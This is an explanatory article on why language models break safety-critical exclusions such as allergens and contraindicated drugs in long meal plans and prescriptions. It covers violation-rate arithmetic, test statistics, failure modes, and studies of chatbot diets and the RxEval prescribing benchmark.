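# Why language models break safety-critical exclusions in long plans, and what prevents it

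## Exclusions, long plans and the arithmetic of one slip

People increasingly use large language models to write plans, such as a week of meals, a list of medicines for a patient, or a series of steps that the model will then carry out itself. Many of these plans have an exclusion, something that must never appear in them. Suppose a person with a peanut allergy asks for a week of meals without peanut, with five dishes a day. The model writes thirty-five dishes with quantities and a shopping list. Thirty-four are fine, but Thursday's dinner is chicken satay with a sauce made mostly of ground peanut.

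The menu would score 97% if marked like a school test, but it fails the person who asked for it because "no peanut" is a *hard constraint*, a condition that every acceptable output must meet, however good the rest of it is. A *preference*, such as "more fish, nothing too spicy", can be met to a greater or lesser degree and traded against other qualities. An *exclusion* is a hard constraint that forbids something, such as an allergen, a drug that a patient's kidney disease makes unsafe (doctors call such a condition a contraindication), or an action that a software agent must not take, like deleting a database. A *requirement* is an instruction to include or do something. The *plan* is the whole output, and an *item* is one unit of it, such as a dish, a prescription or a step.

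Length affects exclusions and requirements differently. "Serve salmon at least once" gets easier as the menu grows, since any one dish can satisfy it. "No peanut" gets harder, since every dish has to comply. (A requirement like "a vegetable with every dinner" also has to hold throughout, and has the same problem.)

A single dish containing peanut can cause a reaction. The *Peanut Allergen Threshold Study (PATS)* gave allergic children 6 mg of peanut, a crumb, because researchers expected that amount to set off a reaction in 5% of peanut-allergic people. Ordinary portions contain far more. *A Food, a Bite, a Sip* estimated the allergen content of everyday foods, and every peanut food in it had at least as much protein per portion as the dose at which about half of allergic children show objective symptoms. Most reactions to tiny doses are not dangerous. *Peanut Can Be Used as a Reference Allergen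 for Hazard Characterization* reports that about 4.5% of people who reacted to 5 mg of peanut protein or less had anaphylaxis, a severe whole-body reaction that can kill. The satay may therefore not injure anyone, but the thirty-four safe dishes do not reduce the risk from it.

Such a slip is possible because of how a model writes. It produces text in *tokens*, pieces about the size of a short word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and that token joins the text from which the model computes the next. The probabilities depend on the parameters the model learned in training and on its *context window*, the text it can take into account. Here the window holds the request and the menu so far. The words "no peanut" are a few of the tokens in that window, and they make some continuations less likely. Unless someone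 adds a separate step, nothing compares the finished menu with the rule. Many current models do write out such a comparison before they answer, but they generate it by the same process as the menu.

### From one dish to a whole week

Call the share of items that break the constraint the *item-level violation rate*, p. The share of whole plans that contain at least one violating item is the *plan-level violation rate*. If violations fall independently of one another, the second follows from the first in two steps. A single dish is safe with probability 1 − p, so all n dishes are safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The plan-level rate is whatever remains:

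plan-level violation rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of wrongly including peanut in each dish, independently of the others, about 30% (1 − 0.99³⁵) of allergic users will get at least one dish with peanut in a weekly plan of thirty-five dishes.

| Item-level rate | 7 dinners | 35 dishes (a week) | 150 dishes (a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.8% | 30% | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 14% |
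| 1 in 35,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

When p is small, the formula is close to n times p, so the highest acceptable p is roughly the target violation rate divided by n. To keep violations to one weekly plan in a thousand, p has to be about 0.001 divided by 35, or roughly 1 in 35,000. That is a demanding standard for a single dish, and it gets stricter in proportion to the length of the plan.

Yann LeCun used a similar-looking formula in 2023 to argue that long outputs are doomed if each token has some fixed chance of being wrong. At 1% per token, only 37% of 100-token texts would come out right. Models clearly do better than that. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the mistake is counting tokens instead of key decisions. By their reading of earlier measurements, only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and the rest become more predictable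 as text accumulates. They suspect that the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text and may level off. Their account is a synthesis of other people's results and not a fitted model, but the advice to count decisions is sound, which is why n stands for dishes here. A menu looks like a bad case by this measure, because each new dish requires a new decision about ingredients, so the number of chances to slip grows in step with the plan.

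### When violations cluster

The formula's weak assumption is that errors are independent. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, apply the same formula to industrial documents such as bills of materials, where ten entries at 90% accuracy leave a 35% chance that the whole list is right. They warn that a model's errors tend to cluster, because one early misreading spoils everything that depends on it, and that this can push the chance of a fully correct output below the formula's figure. But if the accuracy per item is held fixed, clustering raises that chance above the formula's figure.

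At an item-level violation rate of 1%, 100 weekly menus containing 3,500 dishes will have 35 violations on average. If those violations occur independently, they spoil about 30 menus. If they come in fives, because satay sauce planned for Monday is reused every day until Friday, they spoil 7. The same item-level rate can therefore produce a plan-level rate anywhere from 1%, if all 35 violations fall in one menu, to 35%, if no menu has more than one. Clustering means that fewer people are affected, but each of them more heavily. The plan-level rate can't be calculated from the item-level rate alone, so it has to be measured by counting the plans that contain a violation.

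Violations can also cluster around certain inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models huge numbers of variants of the same school mathematics problems, changing only the names and numbers, and looked at where the rare errors fell. In the clearest cases, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures. One model solved a problem about juggling balls almost perfectly except when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, when it repeatedly computed two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. These are arithmetic errors, but a similar pattern would be unsurprising in menus, where peanut is common in some cuisines and absent from others.

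It would also be easy to miss. If one user in ten asked for Southeast Asian food and got peanut in 10% of dishes, while the other nine never got any, over 97% of the Southeast Asian plans would contain peanut. The average item-level rate would still be 1%, and the plan-level rate over all users would be about 10%, which looks better than the 30% from the formula.

### What a clean test can show

Developers usually test whether a model respects an exclusion by generating some plans and looking for violations. If they find none in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true violation rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, a clean test would occur less than one time in twenty. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*,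 Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and advised them to keep it in mind for n above 30.

One clean weekly menu is consistent with a violation rate of more than 8% per dish, and a hundred clean dishes with a rate of 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same statistics to safety tests of AI models, including AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A clean run on all 520 prompts still allows a failure rate of about 0.57%. At that rate per dish, 18% of weekly menus would contain peanut.

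Kaur's argument still leaves small tests useful for ruling out common failures. About 300 clean trials are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 at the 5% level, so 520 are plenty. Small tests are less informative about rarer failures. A clean run of 520 hardly separates a model that fails once in 1,000 trials from one that fails half as often, because it multiplies the odds in favour of the worse model by 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. The target failure rate for the weekly menu was 1 in 35,000 per dish. By the rule of three, showing that takes about 105,000 clean dishes, or 3,000 clean weeks.

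The number of weeks is safer to rely on than the number of dishes. Dishes within one menu are not independent trials, for the reasons given above, so 105,000 dishes may carry much less information than 105,000 independent trials would. Separate menus are closer to independent, provided that the requests vary as real ones do, since 3,000 copies of one prompt would test only that prompt.

Estimating a rare failure rate precisely takes more trials than putting an upper bound on it. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, Kim and colleagues calculate that ordinary random sampling needs about 10 million trials to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the rate. Their method needs fewer because failures cluster on certain inputs. A search procedure finds the inputs on which the model tends to fail, the test samples those heavily, and reweighting corrects for the oversampling. In their best case,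 this cut the number of model runs by a factor of 156. An equivalent test for an allergy would mostly use menus where peanut is a likely ingredient, and weight the results by how often people ask for such menus.

### Four places where an exclusion can fail

The arithmetic assumes a value for p without explaining what causes it. At least four different failures can lead a model to put the same satay dish in the plan.

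*The model does not know that the item contains the excluded thing.* This is most likely with a composite food whose name does not list its ingredients, such as pesto, which contains nuts. The medical equivalent is a brand name that does not mention the drug a patient must avoid. Repeating the rule more firmly will not help, nor will asking several times and taking the majority answer. Arbuzov and colleagues stress that gaps in knowledge recur in every sample, while slips vary from one sample to the next.

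*The model has the relevant fact but doesn't apply the rule.* It answers correctly when asked directly whether satay contains peanut. But when it has to balance calories, cost, cooking time and variety across thirty-five dishes, it fails to apply the exclusion to one of them. Freeman and colleagues found a similar problem in a commercial system that answered engineering questions. When prompts contained many requirements, the model dropped some without saying so, and the resulting documents looked fine because every section was in place.

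*A model can break an exclusion when the forbidden word is the likely next word.* After "pad thai topped with crushed", the most likely next word is "peanuts", and the instruction has to outweigh that likelihood at that point. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) told one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not to use the obvious answer to a question. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of samples when the model was otherwise unlikely to use it, and in 44% when it was otherwise very likely to.

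*The rule is no longer in the context.* A user mentions the allergy at the start of a long session. Hours later, the conversation has outgrown the context window, or the software has replaced the early part with a summary to make room, a step called *compaction*. If the summary leaves out the allergy, the model writes the next menu as it would for someone without the allergy.

These failures call for different repairs. An ingredient database supplies missing knowledge, while restating the rule before each menu helps when the rule has dropped out of the context and perhaps when the model has overlooked it. A violation rate alone does not show which failure occurred, but a follow-up question sometimes can. If the model wrongly answers that satay contains no peanut, the cause was missing knowledge.

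### Scoring each instruction and scoring the whole response

Systematic measurement of this kind of instruction-following became widespread with IFEval, a benchmark introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Because human graders are slow and disagree, and model graders make mistakes, IFEval uses only instructions that a simple program can verify, such as "write at least 25 sentences" or "answer in JSON format". It has 25 kinds of instruction, spread over 541 prompts with one to three instructions each. Two of the kinds are exclusions in the sense used here, one banning a list of words and the other banning commas.

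IFEval reports two scores. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions that the model followed, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of responses in which it followed every one. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 83.6% on the first and 76.9% on the second, while Google's smaller PaLM 2 S scored 55.8% and 43.1%. Both models are long obsolete, but the gap between the two scores persists. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) applies the same style of checking to answers with up to twelve rules, and finds that the whole-response score falls sharply while the per-rule score declines gradually. Other benchmarks increase the length of the output instead, such as *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), which uses tasks of up to 500 chapters.

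IFEval's two scores resemble the item-level and plan-level rates, but they combine several different rules in one response, whereas the menu has one rule that must hold in many items. For an exclusion, even IFEval's instruction-level score applies to the whole text, because one comma anywhere breaks the ban on commas. The score therefore doesn't show whether the model broke the rule once or fifty times.

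The scoring programs are *checkers*, a term that covers any procedure, program or second model that tests an output against a constraint. Checkers make two kinds of mistake. If the forbidden word is "peanut", a menu that opens with "Here is your peanut-free week" fails even if every dish is safe, which is a *false alarm*. A menu with satay on Thursday passes if the word never appears, which is a *missed violation*. Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms with a second, looser score, which also accepts a response if it passes after the program strips the formatting or deletes the first or last line. This score would pass the menu with the harmless opening sentence, but it would also pass a menu whose first line was peanut soup.

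## Elimination diets written by chatbots

An elimination diet leaves out every food that contains a substance the person cannot tolerate. Two months after ChatGPT's release, Niszczota and Rybicka (2023), in *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT*, ran the first systematic test of whether it could write one. They asked it to write 56 diets for hypothetical people with food allergies, and a dietitian assessed the answers. A dietitian can reject a dish whose name doesn't mention the allergen, which a word search could miss.

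The prompts covered fourteen allergens, including peanuts, tree nuts, milk, eggs, fish, soybeans, sesame, celery, mustard and cereals containing gluten. The prompts had four levels. The baseline asked for nothing specific, while harder ones described a person who reacted to two allergens or who also wanted a low-calorie diet. A diet counted as safe if it left out the allergen.

Niszczota told Fox News that four of the 56 diets (7.1%) were unsafe, though Medical Xpress (2023) reported only one. All four were supposed to be nut-free but included almond milk. Mistakes in portions and calories were more common. Some diets had too few calories, usually without a warning, and the menus kept repeating the same foods.

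The average of 7.1% is a little misleading. Fourteen allergens at four levels make 56 diets, so each allergen probably had about four, perhaps a few more where a prompt combined two. If the design was that even, ChatGPT wrote unsafe diets for most or all of the nut allergy cases and for no others. The lack of failures on the other allergens is weak evidence of safety, since by the rule of three, about 50 safe diets are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 6%.

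ChatGPT very likely had the information that almond milk contains almonds. It probably failed to apply the rule, or included almond milk because it is a common ingredient in healthy breakfasts. Each conversation ended after ChatGPT's first answer, with no follow-up questions. A simple word filter would not have helped much, because a search for "nut" misses almond milk and flags butternut squash.

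These results are from ChatGPT as of 28 January 2023, and the model behind it is long obsolete. Niszczota pointed out that the study used few prompts, and expected later studies to send the same prompts many times through OpenAI's API.

### Kidney failure, thyroid disease and gout

Later studies have mostly looked at illnesses other than allergy. In *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning*, Shi, Hamdan and colleagues (2026) tested diets for people whose kidneys have failed and who depend on a machine to filter their blood. These patients have to limit potassium, phosphorus, sodium and fluid while eating plenty of protein. The researchers created 50 hypothetical patients from US statistics and, between February and April 2025, asked four chatbots for a one-day plan for each, with portion sizes and nutrient totals.

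Three reviewers looked for five kinds of usability error in each plan and decided by majority. The most common was the composite-food error, which meant recommending a food made of several ingredients without describing what was in it. Their examples are "Chinese bun" and "Spanish flan". Separately, the researchers compared the nutrient totals printed in each plan with the patient's limits and with government food databases. The results for potassium are set beside the composite-food errors here:

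| Chatbot | Plans with a composite-food error | Stated potassium within 10% of the limit or below it | Stated potassium within 10% of the database value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (o3-mini) | 52% | 96% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% | 100% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 22% | 76% | 20% |

The potassium totals stated in Claude's plans were always within the limit, but only one in ten matched the food in the plan. All four models understated both potassium and phosphorus on average, which is the dangerous direction for these patients, although an inaccurate total doesn't necessarily mean that a plan exceeded the limit. The model generates the total as text, just as it generates the menu, and a limit in the prompt makes a compliant number likely, so a stated total warrants suspicion, as does a label such as "nut-free".

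Plans for patients who asked for a particular cuisine, such as Thai or French, had about twice as many errors as the others (1 per plan against 0.48). These counts pool all five kinds of error, so they don't show that composite foods caused the difference. That explanation is plausible, though, because a request for Thai food encourages the model to name dishes, and the reviewers marked down dishes listed without ingredients. *Large Language Models for Nutritional Counseling* (Hruška, Jílková et al., 2026) reports that every model tested defaulted to Western diets, which also suggests that models handle other cuisines less well.

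The haemodialysis study provides almost no direct evidence about allergies. One of the 50 patients had a fish allergy and another had a peanut allergy, so the four chatbots wrote only eight plans for patients with these allergies. None of the reviewers was a dietitian.

*Med-Diet* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems using 79 anonymised hospital records from real patients. Each system wrote a daily diet for each patient. Four were general models, and the fifth was the researchers' own system, also called Med-Diet, which gives DeepSeek-R1 clinical guidelines for 17 diseases and a fixed template for the plan. Experts rated each diet from 1 to 5 on six qualities without knowing which system had written it. One of these qualities was safety, defined as avoiding foods that could worsen the patient's condition or interact with their drugs.

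The general models sometimes broke exclusions that any specialist would consider basic. GPT-4o suggested kelp soup to patients with hyperthyroidism (an overactive thyroid), although kelp is high in iodine, which the thyroid uses to make its hormones. Llama-3.3-70B suggested purine-rich seafood to patients with gout. The body breaks purines down into uric acid, which in gout forms crystals in the joints and inflames them. Wang and colleagues give these as examples, not counts, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

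In one respect, these exclusions are harder to follow than "no nuts", because the prompt listed the diagnosis and left the model to work out the rule. To reject kelp soup, a model has to recognize that hyperthyroidism calls for limiting iodine and that kelp is high in iodine, and the soup's name is unlikely to mention either iodine or hyperthyroidism.

For common diseases, Med-Diet averaged 4.03 for safety and plain DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.47. It is hard to know what that difference means for a patient, partly because the experts agreed poorly with one another (0.29 for common diseases, where 1 is perfect agreement). A mean rating can also hide a serious mistake, since an otherwise thoughtful diet with one bowl of forbidden kelp soup might still get a 3. In a small side experiment, two nutritionists wrote diets for nine patients with and without Med-Diet's drafts. The drafts raised the diets'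 ratings for accuracy and practicality, but the gain in safety was too small to distinguish from chance.

### What the name of a dish leaves out

In most of these cases, the excluded food is an ingredient in another food. People cook and order by the names of dishes, and the recipes and menus that models learn from use those names too, but an allergy is to a protein in one of the ingredients. Suppose a chatbot writes the following three-day plan, with two main meals a day, and gives only the names of the dishes. The second and third columns are not part of the plan.

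| Dish | Usual ingredients that the name omits | Exclusions it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Monday lunch: pasta with pesto | Pine nuts or cashews, Parmesan | Nuts, milk |
| Monday dinner: grilled chicken, rice and green beans | None of concern | None |
| Tuesday lunch: hummus and cucumber wrap | Tahini, a sesame paste | Sesame |
| Tuesday dinner: shepherd's pie | Worcestershire sauce, butter | Fish, milk |
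| Wednesday lunch: lentil soup | Stock cube, often with celery | Celery |
| Wednesday dinner: chicken satay | Peanuts, soy sauce | Peanut, soybeans, gluten |

The plan is unsafe for people with any of seven common allergies, but none of the seven allergens appears in the names of the six dishes. For example, someone with a fish allergy could not tell from the name "shepherd's pie" that the dish may contain fish. Many cooks season the minced lamb with Worcestershire sauce, which traditionally contains anchovies. People with a sesame allergy have the same problem with Tuesday's lunch, and people with a nut allergy have it on Monday.

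Listing a dish's ingredients helps, but the list can omit what those ingredients contain. "Lamb, onions, carrots, potatoes, butter, Worcestershire sauce" doesn't mention the fish in the Worcestershire sauce. Satay breaks a gluten-free diet if its soy sauce contains wheat, as most soy sauce does. Labels on packaged food may also use technical names. *Individualized Nutritional Counseling Closes Growth and Nutrition Gaps in Infants* includes the list of what mothers had to avoid when their infants reacted to cow's milk. It contains butter, cheese, béchamel sauce, margarine, biscuits and crackers, as well as ingredients such as casein, whey and lactalbumin. A shopper looking for the word "milk" would miss several of them.

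The shepherd's pie is a plausible example. Shi and colleagues found vague recommendations in 8% to 38% of plans, depending on the chatbot, and one they cite is "Homemade Shepherd's Pie", with no instructions for making it.

### Not knowing and not naming

Readers cannot tell from a menu that gives only the names of dishes whether the model has the facts about their ingredients. In the composite-food errors in the haemodialysis study, the models did not name the ingredients. These errors do not show whether the models could have listed the ingredients of a Spanish flan, for example.

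*Identifying and Decomposing Compound Ingredients in Meal Plans Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested this knowledge directly by asking three models to break the compound ingredients in 15 meal plans into their parts. The models received only the name and description of each meal, and they tended to miss oils and seasonings. A missing seasoning hardly changes a calorie count, but it matters a great deal for allergies. In the three-day plan, the fish, the celery, the soybeans and the wheat in the satay all come from seasonings.

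The study reported F1 scores, which combine the share of true ingredients that a model finds with the share of its listed ingredients that are right. A model that lists nine of a dish's ten ingredients, with nothing wrong, scores 0.95 whether the missing one is black pepper or peanut. *OliveGemma* (2026), which tests a small model that identifies food in photographs, includes two examples. The model scored 0.50 when it described a green apple as having yellow skin, a harmless mistake. It scored 0.30 when it took a Russian salad for something with lettuce and cherry tomatoes and missed the boiled eggs, mayonnaise and mustard. The lower score is fair, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the model had missed two major allergens, egg and mustard.

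Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain a current model's error with a dish as familiar as satay, but it is a more plausible explanation for errors with regional dishes and with branded products whose recipes change. *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling* found a similar weakness outside food, when ChatGPT running GPT-4 recommended products to people with skin allergies. Some recommendations were invalid, and others were for products containing cross-reactive substances, which differ from the allergen but can set off the same reaction. The study advises patients to check such suggestions against an allergen database and the current label.

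Sometimes nobody can tell from a food's name whether it is safe, because ingredients also vary between products. For example, only some jars of pesto contain cashews. *Developing a Measure to Assess General Knowledge for Coeliac Disease* allows for this in a questionnaire that asks people to sort foods such as soy sauce, sausages and imitation seafood into "Foods Allowed", "Foods Not Allowed" and "Foods to Question". A menu has no such middle category, because each dish must be either included or left out.

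A model can remove the doubt by writing the ingredients into the plan, such as "pasta with pesto made from basil, olive oil and sunflower seeds". The ingredients are an instruction, so a cook who follows them gets a nut-free pesto whatever other pestos contain, whereas a printed potassium total is a claim about the food that may be false. A checker can also test the listed ingredients, and filtering recipes by ingredient requires such a list. The list must also account for ingredients that are themselves mixtures. In a plan that excludes fish, for example, "Worcestershire sauce" needs either a fish-free brand or a replacement.

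### No count of unsafe dishes

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that counts current models' allergen violations dish by dish, so reviews still rely on the 56 diets from January 2023. *Large language models in clinical nutrition* (Belkhouribchia and Pen, 2025) cites them as showing that ChatGPT excluded allergens in most cases but made critical errors. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, a review from September 2026, also uses them as evidence on allergies.

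The closest measurement in recent models comes from *ShanLiangRen* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested several systems on 300 planning cases and had a nutrition specialist check the results. GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Doubao-seed 2.0 satisfied 87.5% of the users' individual hard constraints, and Gemini 3 satisfied 75%. The researchers' own system, which removes recipes with forbidden ingredients before the model starts writing, satisfied 100%.

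The 87.5% score doesn't show how often a model broke an allergy or food taboo, because the hard constraints also include the number of dishes per meal and a ban on repeating them. The missing 12.5% could be mostly allergens or include none. All of the scores are also exact eighths, which would be a strange coincidence if the specialist had counted hundreds of separate constraints. Perhaps the specialist scored a list of eight kinds of constraint, in which case 87.5% means that a model failed on one kind.

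Other studies address parts of this problem. *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets* examined 35-day plans, some of them from GPT-5.5, that were long enough to reveal rare violations, but it assessed nutrients rather than exclusions. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) counts five banned ingredients (garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar) in each recipe from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It counts by matching words, so a recipe that calls for ready-made béchamel could be counted as butter-free. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation* (2025) tested systems that replace allergens in recipes, but it had a model score allergen safety as one of six qualities, alongside clarity and practicality.

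Hruška and colleagues found that most models gave better nutritional advice in 2026 than in 2025, although safety still varied. *SIMMER* (2026) gave six models 100 cooking tasks each and checked the plans in a simulated kitchen. Depending on the model, 29% to 52% of the plans had a latent failure, which lets the cook carry on but spoils the result or makes it unsafe. This figure covers cooking errors in general and isn't an allergen rate, but it suggests that a plan that reads well and can be followed to the end may still produce unsafe food.

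None of this gives an item-level violation rate to put into the plan-level formula. The 2023 figure of 7.1% of diets can't be converted into one either, because the errors all involved nuts. If each diet had fifteen dishes and the errors were independent, 7.1% would correspond to about one bad dish in 200, but the true rate was much higher for people avoiding nuts and may have been far lower for everyone else.

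To fill this gap, a study would have to report each allergen separately, vary the cuisine, and ask for full ingredient lists. It would count unsafe dishes as well as unsafe plans, and ask the model directly about the contents of each unsafe dish. Generating the menus now takes little effort, but checking them would be slow, at least if a dietitian did it. At one minute per dish, reading the 105,000 clean dishes needed for the weekly-menu target would take 1,750 hours, or about a year's work for one person.

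## Prescribing from a record that lists the patient's allergies

A prescription is easier to check than a menu because hospital records have a field for allergies and each order names a drug, a dose and a route, such as oral or intravenous. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses records of this kind from MIMIC-IV, a research database from a US hospital, to create 1,547 questions about what to prescribe for a particular patient at a particular moment. The questions cover 584 patients and 969 medications.

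Each question opens with a patient profile, which includes age, sex, medical history, allergies and home medications. A timeline of the hospital stay follows, with earlier prescriptions, laboratory results, procedures and radiology reports. The median prompt has 3,111 tokens and the longest has 118,805. The model is then given a lettered list of drugs with doses and routes, seven on average, and has to select every appropriate one without knowing how many there are. The correct answers are the drugs that the hospital's doctors ordered at that moment, two on average and as many as eighteen. Chen and colleagues added five wrong options to each list.

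They chose this format because freely written prescriptions are hard to mark. For example, metoprolol and carvedilol can both be reasonable for heart failure, so a good answer might not match the doctor's.

### Wrong options with one fact removed

Chen and colleagues wanted plausible wrong options, because an absurd one would test very little. They had GPT-5 models write out, step by step, why each correct drug suited the patient, then ignore or alter one step to produce a wrong option. In their example, imaging shows a dense patch in the lower left lung, which suggests pneumonia and calls for an antibiotic. The patient is allergic to penicillin, which rules out penicillin and its chemical relatives, and has end-stage kidney disease, which affects the dose. These steps lead to levofloxacin. Without the allergy step, the natural choice is amoxicillin-clavulanate, a standard treatment that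 contains a penicillin, so it becomes one of the wrong options.

Another automated check rejected options that were too easy or whose faults had no support in the record. Nitrofurantoin would fail this check because it doesn't treat pneumonia, but amoxicillin-clavulanate passes because only this patient's allergy rules it out.

A licensed physician reviewed 95 of the wrong options, taken from 19 questions, and judged 92 clearly inappropriate and three debatable. That is a good result for an automated method, but at the same rate, about 15% of questions with five wrong options would contain at least one debatable option. The physician did not review the correct options, which depend on the hospital doctors' judgement.

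### Exact match is not a violation rate

The main score is *exact match*, the share of questions on which the model selected every correct drug and nothing else. Precision is the share of selected drugs that were correct, recall is the share of correct drugs that the model selected, and F1 combines the two. All four scores are percentages averaged over questions.

| Model | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
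|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.7 | 80.4 | 69.0 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 | 79.2 | 70.3 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1 | 76.5 | 84.6 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.1 | 67.1 | 85.8 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.7 | 57.9 | 68.3 | 58.9 |
| Random choice | 1.1 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 31.3 |

(The paper's abstract gives 46.1% as the best exact match. That is the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest F1, but both GPT-5 models did slightly better on exact match.)

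GPT-5 failed to match the correct answer exactly on 51.3% of questions. An answer fails if it leaves out a needed drug, adds a useless one, or adds one that could kill the patient. Only the last of these breaks an exclusion, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often GPT-5 prescribed something dangerous. Precision doesn't either, because the wrong options include drugs that are merely unnecessary or that belong to a different stage of treatment.

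Exact match on RxEval falls steeply as the number of correct drugs grows. GPT-5 scored 69.2% when one drug was correct and 6.0% when seven or more were. A longer answer requires the model to include more drugs but, unlike a longer weekly menu, gives it no extra chances to pick something forbidden, because there are always five wrong options.

The number of options can't explain the whole drop, either. A question with one correct drug has six options, and a question with seven has twelve. If GPT-5 judged every option independently and equally well, doubling the options would square its exact-match score, lowering it from 69.2% to about 48%. Its actual score was 6.0%, which suggests that the additional correct drugs were harder to recognize. Its low recall suggests that it often left some out. Gemini 3 Flash selects drugs more freely, and its exact-match score fell only from 36.7% to 20.0%.

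Most models also did worse on questions from late in a hospital stay. The timeline averages about 8 events in early questions and 31 in late ones, and 13 of the 16 models had their lowest F1 in the late group. The drop was small for the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 fell from 77.8 to 76.1 and GPT-5's hardly changed, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 75.1 to 68.3. Late questions may also be harder medically, so the length of the record is only one possible cause.

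### Repeating the allergy list

Chen and colleagues examined allergies separately in two models. Gemini 3 Flash selected a drug that the patient was allergic to in 70 questions (4.5% of the whole benchmark), and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 67 (4.3%). The rates must be higher among questions where the patient had a recorded allergy, since the mistake was possible only in those.

The researchers asked the model the same question again in each of these 137 cases, with the allergy list copied word for word to the end of the prompt, just before the space for the answer. They counted a case as fixed if the model no longer selected any drug the patient was allergic to, even if the rest of its answer was wrong. Repeating the list fixed 59 of the 70 cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 58 of the 67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, or 117 of 137 (85.4%) overall.

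The copied list contains no new information. If a model didn't know that amoxicillin is a penicillin, reading the word "penicillins" a second time would not help. So in the cases that the repetition fixed, the model must have known what it needed to and failed to use it, as ChatGPT probably did when it put almond milk in nut-free diets. In the other 20 cases, the model may have lacked the knowledge or overlooked the list twice.

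This inference assumes that the repetition caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues don't report rerunning the original prompts as a control, and some answers might have changed anyway. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to 0, but this doesn't make a model's output fully repeatable. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, found that accuracy could vary by up to 15% between identical runs at settings meant to prevent variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities vary noticeably from run to run when they lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all when they are close to 0 or 1. A model that gives the wrong drug a slightly higher probability than the alternatives is therefore more likely to change its answer than one that gives it a much higher probability.

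Rerunning only the failures adds to the problem because it includes the close calls that went wrong and leaves out the ones that went right, so chance can only improve the result. But chance is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. If a plain rerun had fixed a third of the cases, the repeated list would still account for about half of the 137.

The reason the repetition worked is less clear. It may have helped because models lose track of a line near the top of a long prompt, but other evidence only partly supports this. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) tested how well models retrieve facts from different positions in patient records. Accuracy did vary with position, but it was lowest (37.6%) for facts 70% to 80% of the way through a record, not for those at the start. It was highest (59.5%) for facts 20% to 30% of the way through.

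Repeating the allergy list can also help because a model processes text from left to right. When it reaches the list at the top, it has not yet seen the drugs on offer. A second copy after the options lets the model relate the list to them. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested giving models the whole prompt twice. Without step-by-step reasoning, this significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly worsened them. With reasoning, it improved results in five of 28 comparisons, worsened them in one and made no clear difference in the other 22. The benefit of repeating an allergy list may likewise be smaller for models that reason before they answer.

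The repeated list is also a strong hint that the question is about allergies, so a model that had considered the allergy but given it too little weight might change its answer as readily as one that had missed it. Repeating a different part of the profile, such as the family history, at the end of the prompt would show whether any repetition helps. Asking the model directly whether the patient is allergic to the drug it chose would better test its knowledge.

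Both models are from Google's cheaper, faster Flash line, so the 85.4% may not apply to stronger models. Stronger models can still make the mistake, though. Chen and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.4 prescribed enoxaparin to a patient with a recorded heparin allergy. The result also doesn't apply directly to restating rules in long sessions, where the original rule may have dropped out of the context.

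The main gap in the evidence for adding the list to every prompt is that Chen and colleagues did not rerun the questions that the models had answered safely. Repeating the list might make a model refuse drugs that the patient can take. This kind of false alarm can do harm in hospitals. Recorded penicillin allergies are often inaccurate, as *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) points out, and they are associated with wider use of broad-spectrum antibiotics and more antibiotic-resistant infections. Doctors sometimes have good reason not to treat a recorded allergy as a hard constraint. In an invented question that Chen and colleagues publish in place of real records, a man whose penicillin allergy caused a rash receives ceftriaxone, a relative of penicillin that many such patients tolerate.

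### Overlooked facts and missed conclusions

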